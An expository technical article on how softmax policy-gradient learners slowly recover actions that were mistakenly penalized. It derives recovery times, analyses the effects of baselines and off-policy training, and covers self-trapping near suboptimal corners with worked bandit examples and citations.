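# Vanishing gradients for penalized actions in softmax policy-gradient learners

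## Softmax policies, penalties and the policy gradient

A policy-gradient learner is a reinforcement-learning algorithm that assigns a probability to each available action, draws an action, receives a reward, and shifts the probabilities to raise its expected reward. Many such learners compute the probabilities with the softmax function, which never lets any of them reach zero. Actions that bring poor rewards become rare. However, the expected correction to an action includes the action's own probability as a factor, so a learner that has made a good action rare by mistake is slow to recover.

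Suppose a dispatch program picks one of three routes each round. Route C should give a reward of 1, and routes A and B should give 0, but for a time a broken sensor returns −1 whenever the program picks C. The program starts with equal probabilities and applies the standard update, derived below, with a step size of 1 and nothing subtracted from the reward. Five false readings, which take about 465 rounds on average to occur, cut the probability of C from one in three to about one in 1,580. An engineer then repairs the sensor. The repair has no effect at first, because A and B still give 0, and a reward of 0 leaves the probabilities unchanged. The program must pick C again to receive the corrected reward, which takes about another 1,580 rounds on average.

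Garg, Tosatto and colleagues (2022), in *An Alternate Policy Gradient Estimator for Softmax Policies*, produced the same condition experimentally and called it sub-optimal policy saturation. In one experiment, they set up three actions with mean rewards of 0, 0 and 1 and started the learner with a probability of about 0.9999 on the first. Even at its best settings, the standard learner had learned nothing useful after 1,000 rounds, which is unsurprising because 1,000 draws from such a policy have only about a 4 percent chance of including the good action. In another experiment, they swapped the left and right actions halfway through training on MountainCar, a test task in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. The standard learner did not recover after the swap when it used the settings that had worked best before it.

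### The softmax and the exact gradient

The simplest setting that shows the effect is a bandit, a repeated choice among K actions in which each action a has a mean reward r(a) and nothing carries over from one round to the next. The learner stores one adjustable number per action, the logit θ(a), and the softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

π(a) = exp θ(a) / Σ_b exp θ(b)

The policy depends only on differences between logits, because π(a)/π(b) = exp(θ(a) − θ(b)). After the five false readings, route C's logit is 6.67 below the other two, so C is about 789 times less likely than A.

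The policy's average reward is r̄ = Σ_b π(b) r(b), and training aims to raise it. An action's advantage is r(a) − r̄, the amount by which it beats the policy's current average. To find how r̄ responds to one logit, start with the derivative of the softmax:

∂π(b)/∂θ(a) = π(b) (1{a = b} − π(a))

Here 1{a = b} equals 1 when a and b are the same action and 0 otherwise. Raising θ(a) therefore lifts π(a) and takes probability from every other action in proportion to what that action has. Multiply by r(b) and sum over b:

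∂r̄/∂θ(a) = π(a) r(a) − π(a) Σ_b π(b) r(b) = π(a) [r(a) − r̄]

This is the exact gradient. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, write the resulting update as a step of size η times this quantity, added to each logit. The advantage fixes the direction of the movement and the probability scales it. An action with probability 0.001 and an advantage of 0.5 gets the same push as an action with probability 0.5 and an advantage of 0.001. Mei and Osband (2026), in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, describe the consequence for a policy that has settled on the wrong action: the logit of the best action always rises, but its own small probability throttles the rise. (The natural policy gradient, a rescaled variant, drops the factor π(a).)

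A three-action example from Mei and colleagues' paper gives the size of the effect. The rewards are 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1, and the policy puts probabilities of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.94 on them, so nearly all of its weight sits on the worst action. The average reward is 0.010 + 0.045 + 0.094 = 0.149, and the advantages are 0.851, 0.751 and −0.049. Multiplying each by its probability gives the exact gradient:

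- action 1: 0.01 × 0.851 = +0.0085
- action 2: 0.05 × 0.751 = +0.0376
- action 3: 0.94 × (−0.049) = −0.0461

With Mei and colleagues' step size of 0.4, one update raises the best action's probability from 0.0100 to 0.0102. Its gradient is the smallest of the three actions', although its advantage is the largest.

### The sampled update

A learner in practice does not know the mean rewards. It draws one action A from its policy, observes one reward R, and changes every logit by the step size times

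(R − b)(1{A = a} − π(a))

The baseline b is often a running average of past rewards. When R exceeds b, the logit of the drawn action goes up and all the others go down. The reverse happens when R is below b.

The average of this update over the learner's own draws is the exact gradient. Action c comes up with probability π(c) and pays r(c) on average, so the expected change to θ(a) is

Σ_c π(c)(r(c) − b)(1{c = a} − π(a)) = π(a)(r(a) − b) − π(a)(r̄ − b) = π(a)[r(a) − r̄]

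The baseline cancels. It may take any value, or change from round to round, provided it does not depend on the action just drawn.

Williams (1992) gave the general form of this rule for neural networks, called REINFORCE, in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning* and proved that its average update points in a direction that increases expected reward. The special case for a softmax over K actions is the gradient bandit algorithm in Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook. Baudry, Johnson and colleagues study this algorithm in *Does Stochastic Gradient really succeed for Bandits?*

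The table shows the sampled update for the same three actions, with noise-free rewards, a baseline equal to the average reward of 0.149, and a step size of 1.

| Action drawn | Probability of the draw | R − b | Change to θ(1) | Change to θ(2) | Change to θ(3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | +0.851 | +0.8425 | −0.0426 | −0.7999 |
| 2 | 0.05 | +0.751 | −0.0075 | +0.7135 | −0.7059 |
| 3 | 0.94 | −0.049 | +0.0005 | +0.0025 | −0.0029 |
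| Average, weighted by probability | | | +0.0085 | +0.0376 | −0.0461 |

The bottom row matches the exact gradient, but no single draw gives an update close to it. In 94 rounds out of 100, the logits barely move. Once in 100 rounds, on average, the learner draws the best action and its logit rises by 0.84. Almost all of the expected change in a rare action's logit comes from rare draws.

### What counts as a penalty

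The update depends on the reward R only through R − b, so the sign of R alone does not determine whether the drawn action's logit rises or falls. The third action in the table has a reward of +0.1, which is below the baseline of 0.149, so drawing it lowers its logit. With a reward of −1 and a baseline of −2, drawing an action raises its logit. From here on, a penalized action is one for which R − b is negative.

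An action can switch between being reinforced and being penalized during training, even though its reward stays the same. Under the exact gradient, this depends on whether its reward is above or below the average reward, which changes with the policy. The second action, whose reward is 0.9, has an advantage of +0.751 while the policy is concentrated on the third action. Once the policy has moved almost entirely to the first action, the average reward is close to 1.0 and the second action's advantage is close to −0.1.

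Although the baseline drops out of the expected update, it changes the effect of each draw. With a baseline of zero in the example, every draw raises the logit of the action drawn. In 94 rounds out of 100 the learner draws the worst action, which raises that action's logit by 0.006 and lowers the best action's by 0.001. The rare draws of the best action each raise its logit by 0.99, which more than makes up the loss on average. Williams considered the two-action case in which the reward is always positive and depends only on the action. He described the path with a zero baseline as a kind of biased random walk, whereas a baseline anywhere between the two rewards moves the learner toward the better action on every draw.

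Baselines are traditionally used to reduce the variance of the updates. *Beyond variance reduction* (2020) tested whether this explains their whole effect by running a three-action bandit under the natural policy gradient, with baselines chosen to give identical variance. The learning curves still differed. With a low baseline, the learner committed to whatever it had already tried, because almost any reward then reinforces the chosen action. With a high baseline, it moved away from its recent choices. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) takes up the suggestion that this effect on commitment may matter more than variance. The effect matters when the learner has come to neglect a good action, because a low baseline strengthens the currently favoured action each time it is chosen, while a high baseline weakens it.

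### On-policy and off-policy training

The calculation that turned the sampled update into the exact gradient relies on actions drawn from the current policy, which is called on-policy training. Training is off-policy when the actions come from another source, such as an older version of the policy, a different policy or a recorded data set. Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*, note that the plain method needs on-policy samples for an unbiased estimate, but that practitioners routinely run it off-policy, including on language models. Practitioners may do this to reuse stored experience, to let data collection and training proceed at different speeds, or to avoid generating fresh samples after every update.

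Suppose the actions come from a policy μ while the learner updates π. The same sum as before now gives an expected change to θ(a) of

μ(a)(r(a) − b) − π(a)(r̄_μ − b)

where r̄_μ is the average reward under μ. The action's own reward enters with the weight μ(a), so a low π(a) no longer shields the action from new evidence, good or bad. In the running example, data drawn evenly from all three actions would push the logit of the best action by 0.278 per update on average, about 33 times the on-policy figure of 0.0085.

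Off-policy, the baseline no longer cancels either, so it changes the expected update as well as its variance. Collecting the terms in b leaves −b(μ(a) − π(a)), which is zero only where the two policies agree. A negative baseline therefore pulls π toward μ, and a positive one pushes it away. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) derives this regularizing effect for negative baselines and confirms that the baseline does not affect the expected update when μ equals π. For a version of the method that also penalizes the learner for departing from a reference policy, Cao and colleagues show that shifting the baseline by a constant can make the learner cautious about actions with little data.

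A classical correction multiplies each sampled update by the importance weight π(A)/μ(A). This restores the exact gradient in expectation, including the factor π(a), but it adds variance. When one reward follows a long sequence of choices, the weight is a product of one ratio per choice, and its variance typically grows exponentially with the length of the sequence. Cao and colleagues therefore judge the full correction impractical for language models.

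### Exact gradients, sampled gradients and regret

Theorists often analyse the exact gradient, although learners in practice don't have access to it. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), a bandit analysis of imperfect reward signals, lists exact gradients among its three main simplifications. Assuming exact gradients removes sampling noise. If a learner given every mean reward still escapes slowly from a bad policy, the cause is the softmax and the gradient, and better reward estimates will not fix it. In the three-action experiment described earlier, Garg and colleagues found that a learner given the expected update instead of samples also failed to learn from the saturated start.

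A learner that uses the exact gradient follows one fixed path from a given start, and the best action's logit rises at every step, however slightly. A learner that samples its actions can go hundreds of rounds without drawing the best one, while other draws move that action's logit up or down. Two sampled runs from the same start can end up far apart. A theorem about exact gradients therefore does not establish what a sampled learner will do, and a single failed run with samples does not show that the expected update was at fault.

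Papers on sampled learners usually measure performance by regret, the total reward lost compared with always choosing the best action. Each round adds the gap between the best mean reward and the policy's average, which is 1.0 − 0.149 = 0.851 in the running example. Regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds if the policy doesn't change, but much more slowly if the learner settles on the best action quickly enough. *A Lyapunov Analysis of Softmax Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (Lattimore, 2026) bounds the regret of the sampled update when the step size is small enough relative to the smallest gap between the best mean reward and a lower one.

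The two kinds of result also measure success differently. Mei and colleagues prove that a learner on the exact gradient eventually reaches the best action from any starting policy, and that its shortfall in reward shrinks at least as fast as a constant divided by the number of updates. The constant depends on the best action's lowest probability during learning, and it can be enormous. Baudry and colleagues state the consequence in terms of time, noting that once the best action has become too improbable, recovery may take exponentially long even with exact gradients.

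## Decay and recovery with two actions

When a learner has only two actions, the exact gradient reduces to one differential equation with a closed-form solution. This solution shows how long a mistaken penalty takes to suppress an action and how long correct rewards take to restore it. For a rare action, the recovery time is approximately a constant divided by the action's probability.

### Rare draws and large updates

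As the earlier three-action example showed, a rare action's expected update is small, but each draw of the action produces a large update because the factor 1 − π(a) is close to 1.

Li (2025), in *Logit Dynamics in Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, works out the length of the whole update, taken over all the logits together. If the learner draws action A, the length is

step size × |R − b| × √(1 − 2π(A) + Σ_b π(b)²)

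Suppose one action has probability 0.001 and the other 0.999. The square root is 1.413 when the learner draws the rare action, close to its upper limit of √2, and 0.0014 when it draws the common one. If both rewards are equally far from the baseline, one draw of the rare action moves the logits as far as 999 draws of the common one. Li regards this as useful self-regulation, in which the learner adapts quickly to surprising experiences and changes little after expected ones. That is true of each draw, but it does not speed up recovery per round, because the learner waits 1,000 rounds on average for the large update.

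The sampled update is large because a learner that sees only one reward per round must divide by the drawn action's probability to be right on average, and this division cancels the factor π(a). Morrill, Saleh and colleagues (2022) point out in *Interpolating Between Softmax Policy Gradient and Neural Replicator Dynamics* that the division cancels nothing in neural replicator dynamics, an alternative algorithm whose expected update lacks that factor. Its sampled updates therefore vary more.

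Random variation in the updates also shrinks near a corner, though more slowly than the average update does. *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (2024) bounds the expected squared length of the sampled gradient by 4R²(1 − π(k)), where R is the largest possible reward and k is the leading action. With two actions and |R − b| equal to 1, the expected squared length is exactly 2p(1 − p), where p is the rare action's probability. The root-mean-square length therefore shrinks like √p, compared with p for the average update. Garg and colleagues conclude that noisy rewards do not help the standard learner leave a corner, because both the mean and the variance of its update vanish there.

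### The exact recovery time

Suppose a fault made action a rare, and an engineer has since repaired the fault. Action a now earns Δ more reward than the other action and has probability p. The average reward is pΔ above the other action's reward, so the advantage of a is (1 − p)Δ and the advantage of the other action is −pΔ. Multiplying each advantage by its action's probability gives a gradient of +p(1 − p)Δ for a's logit and −p(1 − p)Δ for the other action's logit.

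Let x be the logit of a minus the logit of the other action, which is the log-odds of choosing a. If the steps are small, x changes smoothly:

dx/dt = 2Δ p(1 − p)

Time t is the number of updates multiplied by the step size. In *A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits*, Lattimore (2026) models the sampled learner in continuous time and obtains the same average drift, with random fluctuations around it. The drift is always positive, so with two actions the learner shifts toward the better one on average from any starting point.

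Because p = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), the product p(1 − p) equals 1/(2 + 2 cosh x). Substituting this and separating the variables gives

(1 + cosh x) dx = Δ dt

Recovery starts at x = −L, where L is the log-odds gap, and ends at x = 0, where the two actions are equally probable. Integrating between these points gives the recovery time:

T = (L + sinh L)/Δ

For a large gap, sinh L is close to e^L/2. Since 1/p = 1 + e^L at the start, the recovery time is close to 1/(2pΔ).

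| Log-odds gap L | Starting probability of a | Recovery time T | Approximation 1/(2pΔ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 8.4 | 5.6/Δ | 4.2/Δ |
| 5 | 1 in 149 | 79/Δ | 75/Δ |
| 10 | 1 in 22,027 | 11,023/Δ | 11,014/Δ |

Dividing T by the step size gives the number of updates. With a step size of 0.1 and a reward gap of 0.5, a learner recovers from L = 2 in about 113 updates and from L = 10 in about 220,000.

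The learner makes almost no visible progress for most of that time. While p is small, it grows at a rate of about 2Δp², so the first doubling takes half of the whole recovery. From L = 10, the learner spends about 5,500/Δ raising the probability from 1 in 22,000 to 1 in 11,000, while its average reward rises by less than 0.0001Δ. The final rise from 0.1 to 0.5 takes only 6.6/Δ. A plot of the reward would show a long flat stretch followed by a sudden jump, and during the flat stretch the learner would look the same as one that had already found the best action.

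The formula also explains the failure in Garg and colleagues' three-action experiment, where the favoured action started with a logit lead of 10. The third action gave the same reward as the favoured one and hardly affects the calculation. With Δ = 1, the number of updates needed to recover is about 11,000 divided by the step size. Recovering within 1,000 updates would therefore require a step size of about 11, even with exact mean rewards.

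### Why on-policy penalties limit themselves

The fall follows the same equation with the sign reversed. If the fault makes the reward for a appear Δ′ lower than the reward for the other action, the learner takes time (L + sinh L)/Δ′ to go from even odds to a gap of L. After a long time t of penalizing a, its probability is therefore close to 1/(2Δ′t). With Δ′ = 1, the probability is about 1 in 190 after 100 units of time, 1 in 2,000 after 1,000 and 1 in 20,000 after 10,000.

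The factor π(a) slows the mistaken decline as well as its correction, because each reduction in the action's probability weakens the next expected penalty. Without the factor, as in the natural policy gradient, the log-odds would fall by Δ′ per unit of time, and the probability would reach about e^(−100) after 100 units instead of 1 in 190. This limit on the speed of decline depends on the learner drawing its own actions, and penalties from other sources can lower the probability faster.

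Dividing the recovery time by the time spent penalizing gives

recovery time / penalizing time = Δ′/Δ

If the mistaken and true reward gaps are equal, the learner needs as long to recover as it spent learning the mistake. The ratio of recovery time to learning time changes when the gaps differ, but not when the step size changes, provided the steps stay small. For example, if a faulty sensor makes an action look worse by 1 for 1,000 updates, and the action is really better by 0.1, the learner needs about 10,000 updates to return to even odds.

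The same slowness appears when the suppressed action really is worse. After t updates, its remaining probability still lowers the average reward by about 1/(2t). Mei and colleagues prove that, for any number of actions, exact-gradient updates with a step size of at most 1 eventually leave a shortfall of at least Δ²/(6t), where Δ is the gap between the best and second-best rewards. Optimization theorists count this slow convergence as a weakness of the softmax gradient, but if the rewards may later change, it has the benefit of keeping the rejected action easier to recover for longer.

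In *Neural Replicator Dynamics*, Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019) studied a switch of this kind without sampling. Their learner plays matching pennies, a game in which it wins 1 if it matches the opponent's choice of heads or tails and loses 1 otherwise. The opponent plays heads for the first 40 percent of the rounds and tails for the rest, and the learner sees the reward each of its choices would have earned. The equation above implies that a policy-gradient learner with small steps would return to even odds after another 40 percent of the rounds.

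The comparison algorithm was Hedge, which adds each action's full reward to its logit, without the factor π(a). Its log-odds rise at a constant rate before the switch and fall at the same rate afterwards, so it too needs another 40 percent of the rounds to reach even odds. Equal fall and recovery times are therefore not specific to the softmax policy gradient. For a given gap L, the factor π(a) increases the recovery time from L/Δ to (L + sinh L)/Δ. This matters most when the gap comes from something other than penalties during learning, such as a bad starting policy.

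Hennes and colleagues nevertheless found a difference in regret, measured against the best single choice for the whole run. Hedge's regret stayed nearly constant as the runs grew longer, while the policy gradient's grew roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, even when they tuned its step size separately for each run length. They attribute the difference to the factor π(a), which slows the rise of the logit of tails after the switch. At least part of the extra regret also comes from the policy gradient's slow approach to whichever choice is currently winning.

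### A sampled example

A learner that samples its actions receives penalties one at a time. Suppose it starts at even odds with a step size of 0.5 and no baseline. Action a mistakenly gets a reward of −1 and the other action gets 0, so the logits change only when the learner samples a. Each such sample lowers the logit of a by 0.5(1 − p), where p is the current probability of a, and raises the other logit by the same amount, which reduces the log-odds of a by 1 − p.

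The first penalty reduces the log-odds by 0.5 and the probability from 0.5 to 0.378. The second reduces the log-odds by 0.622 and the probability to 0.246. After five penalties the probability is 0.025, and from then on each penalty reduces the log-odds by almost exactly 1, which divides the probability by about e, or 2.7.

Suppose the fault disappears after the chosen number of penalties and action a begins to give a reward of +1. The table shows the average number of rounds in each phase. Recovery is complete when action a is at least as probable as the other action.

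| Penalties received | Probability of a afterwards | Average rounds for the penalties to arrive | Average rounds to recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 4 | 4.6 | 6.5 |
| 4 | 1 in 17 | 16 | 29 |
| 6 | 1 in 107 | 74 | 180 |
| 8 | 1 in 770 | 470 | 1,200 |
| 10 | 1 in 5,700 | 3,300 | 9,000 |

Ten rewards of +1 undo the ten penalties, so recovery takes no more draws of a than the decay did. The learner doesn't draw a in nearly all of the 9,000 rounds. On average, the first reward takes about 5,700 rounds and the second about 2,100, while the last five take fewer than 70 in total. The wait for the first reward also varies widely between runs. It ends within about 3,900 rounds in half of them, but lasts more than 17,000 in one run in twenty.

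Recovery takes 2.7 times as long as the fall because the learner draws action a at different probabilities in the two phases. It drew a for its tenth penalty when the probability was 1 in 2,100. That penalty cut the probability to 1 in 5,700, and the learner must draw a at this lower probability to get its first reward. Smaller steps reduce this difference. For the same gap and step size, the exact formula gives about 5,700 updates in each direction, between the two sampled figures.

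With a larger step size, each penalty lowers the action's probability more. At a step size of 1, ten penalties would reduce it to about 1 in 86 million, but the learner would need about 14 million rounds on average to draw the action ten times. Under on-policy training, the number of penalties cannot be chosen independently of the number of rounds, because each penalty makes the next one less likely. Even at the original step size of 0.5, the learner would receive only about fifteen penalties in a million rounds.

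### How far sampled penalties can push an action

A short calculation turns this pattern into a limit on the average. In the example above, the odds against a are (1 − p)/p. In any round the learner draws a with probability p, and the penalty multiplies the odds by at most e. The expected increase in the odds is therefore at most

p × (e − 1) × (1 − p)/p = (e − 1)(1 − p)

The expected odds against the penalized action rise by less than 1.72 per round, however rare the action has become. After n rounds, they are at most 1 + 1.72n. For 3,300 rounds, this bound is about 5,700 to 1, in line with the table.

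Lattimore's diffusion paper contains a version for any number of actions. If all logits start at zero and the step size is at most 1, the probability that a given logit falls below −log(n/δ) within n rounds is at most δ, where δ is any chosen failure probability. Lattimore later proved the same bound for the ordinary round-by-round update, with rewards between 0 and 1 and a step size η of at most 1/2.

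The proof bounds the growth of e^(−θ(a)), which increases as the logit θ(a) falls. Its expected increase in one round is at most (η + η²) π(a) e^(−θ(a)). The logits always sum to zero, so the largest is at least zero and π(a) is at most e^(θ(a)). The expected increase per round is therefore at most η + η², and the expected value after n rounds is at most n. A standard inequality for random processes turns this into a bound on the logit's lowest value over the whole run.

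Over 10,000 rounds, for example, a logit has at most a 1 percent chance of ever falling below −13.8. Over 10 million rounds, the threshold is −20.7. The proof relies only on the range of the rewards and on the learner sampling from its own policy, so the limit still holds if a fault changes the rewards partway through. The limit is somewhat loose with two actions, because their logits are −L/2 and L/2. The lemma therefore allows a gap of 2 log(n/δ), but the exact calculation gives a gap that grows only like log n.

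Jia and Ouyang (2026), in *Convergence and Regret of the Policy Gradient for Multi-Armed Bandits*, extend the limit to learners that start with unequal probabilities. In a continuous-time model, they show that for each suboptimal action, the expected value of e^(−θ(a)) at time t is at most its starting value plus a constant times t. The bound covers the mistakenly penalized action during a fault because that action is suboptimal under the rewards the learner receives. If the action's logit starts at −10, the starting value is about 22,000. With a constant of 1, the bound takes about 22,000 units of time to double, which corresponds to a fall of only 0.7 in the logit.

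### What "exponentially slow" refers to

Mei and Osband say that a softmax learner's progress near a suboptimal corner can be exponentially slow. With two actions, whether this is true depends on the quantity we measure recovery time against.

Recovery time grows exponentially with the log-odds gap L, which is a natural measure because the learner stores and adjusts logits. Each extra unit of L multiplies the recovery time by about 2.7, and a gap of 50 would take about 2.6 × 10²¹/Δ to close. Recovery time is also roughly exponential in the number of penalties received, because each penalty to a rare action widens the gap by about the same amount. In the sampled example, every two further penalties multiply the recovery time by about seven.

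Recovery time grows only in proportion to 1/p, where p is the action's probability. An action with a probability of one in a million needs about 500,000/Δ units of time to recover. If on-policy penalties suppressed the action, recovery time is proportional to the time the suppression took. Setting the starting logits can create a logit gap of 50 instantly, but on-policy penalties with a reward gap of 1 would need 2.6 × 10²¹ units of time to produce it.

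The same care is necessary with claims of faster recovery. Mei and Osband propose a modified gradient and, for the version that ignores all actions with negative advantages, bound the time to escape a corner by

(4K/(Δ ε)) × log(π(j)/π(1))

Here j is the action that dominates the corner, action 1 is the best action, Δ is the reward gap between them, and ε is the total starting probability of all actions other than j. The bound applies close to the corner, when the best action has at least a fair share of ε. The paper describes the bound as logarithmic in the initial probability ratio and as an exponential improvement. With two actions, however, ε is the best action's starting probability p, so the bound is proportional to log(1/p)/p, which is no better than the 1/(2pΔ) of the ordinary gradient. The modification can help when other actions hold the learner back, but it does not remove the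 factor π(a).

*Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* (2021) uses the word in yet another sense, for chains of decisions in which the best action's logit at later stages keeps falling while the learner is still learning what to do at earlier stages.

### Bounds for any number of actions

With more than two actions there is no comparable formula, but the best action's probability still governs the known bounds. Mei and colleagues start from an inequality between the length of the exact gradient and the shortfall in reward:

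‖gradient‖ ≥ π(a*) × (r(a*) − r̄)

Here a* is the best action. This relation is a Łojasiewicz inequality. It ensures that the gradient does not vanish while the policy is still short of the best reward, so the learner cannot stop permanently at a suboptimal policy. The inequality is non-uniform because its coefficient π(a*) varies with the policy, and the guarantee weakens as the best action becomes rare. With two actions, the gradient's length is exactly √2 p times the shortfall in reward.

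Mei and colleagues use a three-action example to show that no better analysis could remove the dependence on π(a*). The actions have rewards 5, 4 and 4 and probabilities 2ε, 1/2 − 2ε and 1/2. When ε is small, the policy's expected reward is almost 1 below the best reward, yet the gradient's length is at most 3ε. At ε = 0.001, the shortfall is 0.998 and the gradient's length is 0.0024.

The inequality leads to a convergence rate in two steps. For rewards between 0 and 1 and a step size of 2/5, each update raises the average reward by at least one fifth of the squared length of the gradient. If c is the lowest probability that the best action ever reaches and s is the current shortfall, each update therefore reduces s by at least c²s²/5. It follows that 1/s grows by at least c²/5 per update, and after t updates

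s ≤ 5/(c²t)

This O(1/(c²t)) rate is the convergence guarantee described earlier, with its constant written out. It holds from any start because c is always above zero. If the learner starts with equal probabilities and correct rewards, c is at least 1/K and the bound becomes 5K²/t. Recovery under the exact gradient can therefore be very long only if something has already made the best action rare. With two actions, c is the best action's probability at the start of recovery, but with more actions that probability may fall further before it rises.

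The bound can exaggerate the delay. In the earlier example, with a probability of 1 in 5,700 and a reward gap of 1, the bound guarantees a shortfall below one half (even odds) only after about 320 million updates, while the two-action formula gives about 7,100 at the same step size. *A Short Note on Soft-max and Policy Gradients in Bandits Problems* (Walton, 2020) shows in continuous time that the shortfall decreases at a rate of at least π(a*)²s², where π(a*) is the probability at each moment. With two actions the true rate is 2p²s², so this lower bound on the rate is half the true value. The much larger exaggeration in the delay comes from treating the probability as if it stayed at its lowest value, c, when it actually rises at an accelerating rate.

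A lower bound comes from Mei, Xiao and colleagues, in *Escaping the Gravitational Pull of Softmax* (2020). For any step sizes up to 1, they prove that there is a starting policy from which the exact gradient cannot leave a suboptimal corner before

C/(Δ π₁(a*))

updates. Here π₁(a*) is the best action's starting probability and C is a positive constant. Until then the shortfall stays at or above 0.9Δ. The theorem promises only that such a starting policy exists. The two-action formula shows that every sufficiently small starting probability produces the same delay, with C close to 1/2 at a step size of 1.

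They also measured the delay in bandits where the best action's reward was Δ higher than the others, which all had equal rewards. As they lowered the best action's starting probability, the escape time came closer to being exactly proportional to 1/π₁(a*). These runs used full gradients and fixed rewards, so neither unlucky draws nor a changing environment contributed to the delay. They attribute it to the factor π(a) in the gradient.

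## More than two actions, and chains of decisions

With two actions, the exact gradient always raises the probability of the better one. With three or more, the best action's probability can fall for thousands of updates, even when the gradient is computed from the true mean rewards. The best action's logit still rises at every update, but the leading action's logit can rise faster, and softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. In a chain of decisions, a learner may also penalize the right early choice until it has learned what to do later.

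### How a worse action protects the leader

Suppose a learner with three actions puts nearly all its probability on the second-best one, the leader. Let p be the probability of the best action and q the probability of the worst. The best action pays Δ more than the leader, and the leader pays D more than the worst action. The average reward is then close to the leader's reward plus pΔ minus qD, so the leader's advantage is about qD − pΔ. Multiplying each advantage by the action's probability gives the rates at which the exact gradient changes the three logits:

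- best action: +pΔ
- leader: qD − pΔ
- worst action: −qD

The leader has a small advantage but a probability close to 1, so the gradient on its logit is nearly equal to that advantage. With p = 0.001, q = 0.01, Δ = 0.1 and D = 0.8, the best action's advantage of 0.1 is about 13 times the leader's 0.0079, but the leader's logit rises 79 times as fast.

Mei and Osband call this self-trapping. The worst action keeps the average reward below the leader's reward, so the leader has a positive advantage. As the leader's probability grows, p shrinks, and the best action's logit rises even more slowly. With two actions, q is zero, so the leader's advantage is negative and self-trapping cannot occur.

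The same calculation works for any number of actions. Near a corner, the log-odds of the best action against the leader change at the rate

2pΔ + Σ (probability × lead over the leader) − Σ (probability × shortfall from the leader)

The first sum runs over any other actions better than the leader, and the second over the actions worse than it. Mei and Osband call the better actions allies and the worse ones harmful. These labels apply only at a given corner, since an ally that helps the learner leave one corner can become the leader at the next.

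### The bad region

With three actions, the best action gains on the leader near the corner only if 2pΔ exceeds qD, which means

p/q > D/(2Δ)

Mei and Osband call the part of the policy space where this fails the bad region. For rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1, the threshold for p/q, the best action's probability divided by the worst's, is 0.8/0.2 = 4. The best action must therefore be four times as probable as the worst before it starts to catch up. With a second reward of 0.99, the threshold is 44.5. Mei and colleagues prove that, with three actions, the best action's probability never falls again once p/q reaches the threshold. Below the threshold, the outcome depends on which of the two better actions is ahead.

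A learner that starts with equal probabilities avoids the trap if it has exact gradients and correct rewards. Lattimore gives an expression for the drift that shows why. The log-odds of the best action against any other action a change at a rate proportional to

π(a)Δ(a) + (π(a*) − π(a)) × (r(a*) − r̄)

where a* is the best action and Δ(a) is its reward lead over a. The first term is always positive, and the second can be negative only if a is already more probable than a*. If the best action starts level with the others, it moves ahead and stays there.

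### An example with rewards 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1

Mei and colleagues start the learner at probabilities of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.94, the policy used earlier to illustrate the exact gradient. With a step size of 0.4, the first update changes each logit by 0.4 times its gradient. Each new probability is the old one multiplied by the exponential of its logit change, then divided by the sum of these products, 0.9836.

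| Action | Reward | Probability before | Change in logit | Before dividing | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.0100 | +0.0034 | 0.0100 | 0.0102 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.0500 | +0.0150 | 0.0508 | 0.0516 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.9400 | −0.0184 | 0.9228 | 0.9382 |

Both of the better actions become more probable, but the ratio of action 2's probability to action 1's rises from 5.00 to 5.06. Lattimore's expression gives the same direction of change. Its first term is 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005, and its second is −0.04 × 0.851 = −0.034.

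The learner starts with 94 percent of its probability on the worst action, but quickly leaves it and moves to action 2, whose corner traps it. In a numerical integration of the gradient equation, the best action's probability rises to about 0.03 in the first 40 updates, while the worst action is losing its share. It then falls to about 0.004 by around update 2,000 before climbing again. Mei and colleagues report that the learner needs more than 7,000 updates to escape.

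They also swapped the two small probabilities, starting the learner at 0.05, 0.01 and 0.94. It came close to the best policy within 100 updates. The worst action was just as dominant as before, and p/q was still far below 4, but the best action was more probable than action 2 and gained most of the probability that the worst action lost.

The worst action causes most of the delay. If we remove it and let actions 1 and 2 share all the probability in the same one-to-five ratio, the two-action formula gives a recovery time of about 100 updates. Including the worst action makes recovery more than 70 times as long, even though the learner soon almost stops choosing it.

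### How much time the worst action adds

Near the leader's corner, the logit rates above give two equations for the small probabilities p and q:

d(log p)/dt = 2Δp − Dq

d(log q)/dt = Δp − 2Dq

While Δp is much smaller than Dq, log q falls twice as fast as log p, so p²/q stays roughly constant. If the worst action's probability q falls a hundredfold, the best action's probability p therefore falls about tenfold. The best action remains much rarer than before, even after the worst action has faded.

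The two equations also have a simple solution for the remaining time to escape:

T ≈ 1/(2Δp) + Dq/(6Δ²p²)

As a check, differentiating T and substituting the two equations gives exactly −1, as it must for a remaining time. The first term of T is the two-action recovery time for a rare action. The second is the delay that the worst action adds, and it multiplies the total by 1 + Dq/(3Δp).

After roughly 200 updates in the example, the learner has about 98 percent of its probability on action 2, about 0.75 percent on the best action and about 1 percent on the worst. The two-action term alone gives an estimate of about 1,700 more updates. The multiplier of about 4.5 raises that estimate to about 7,500, which is close to the reported escape time.

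The formula also shows how recovery depends on the reward gap. In a separate experiment, Mei and Osband gave three actions rewards of 1, 1 − Δ and 0 and reduced Δ from 0.5 to 0.01. They started the logits at −1, 5 and 1, which puts about 98 percent of the probability on the second action, and measured the time until the best action's logit overtook the leader's. This time grew faster than 1/Δ. For this start, the formula gives about 47,000 units of time at Δ = 0.1 and about 5 million at Δ = 0.01. The second term contains 1/Δ², so the growth is quadratic rather than exponential, and a gap ten times narrower makes the escape about a hundred times longer. With two actions, it would be only ten times longer.

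### Six actions and random starts

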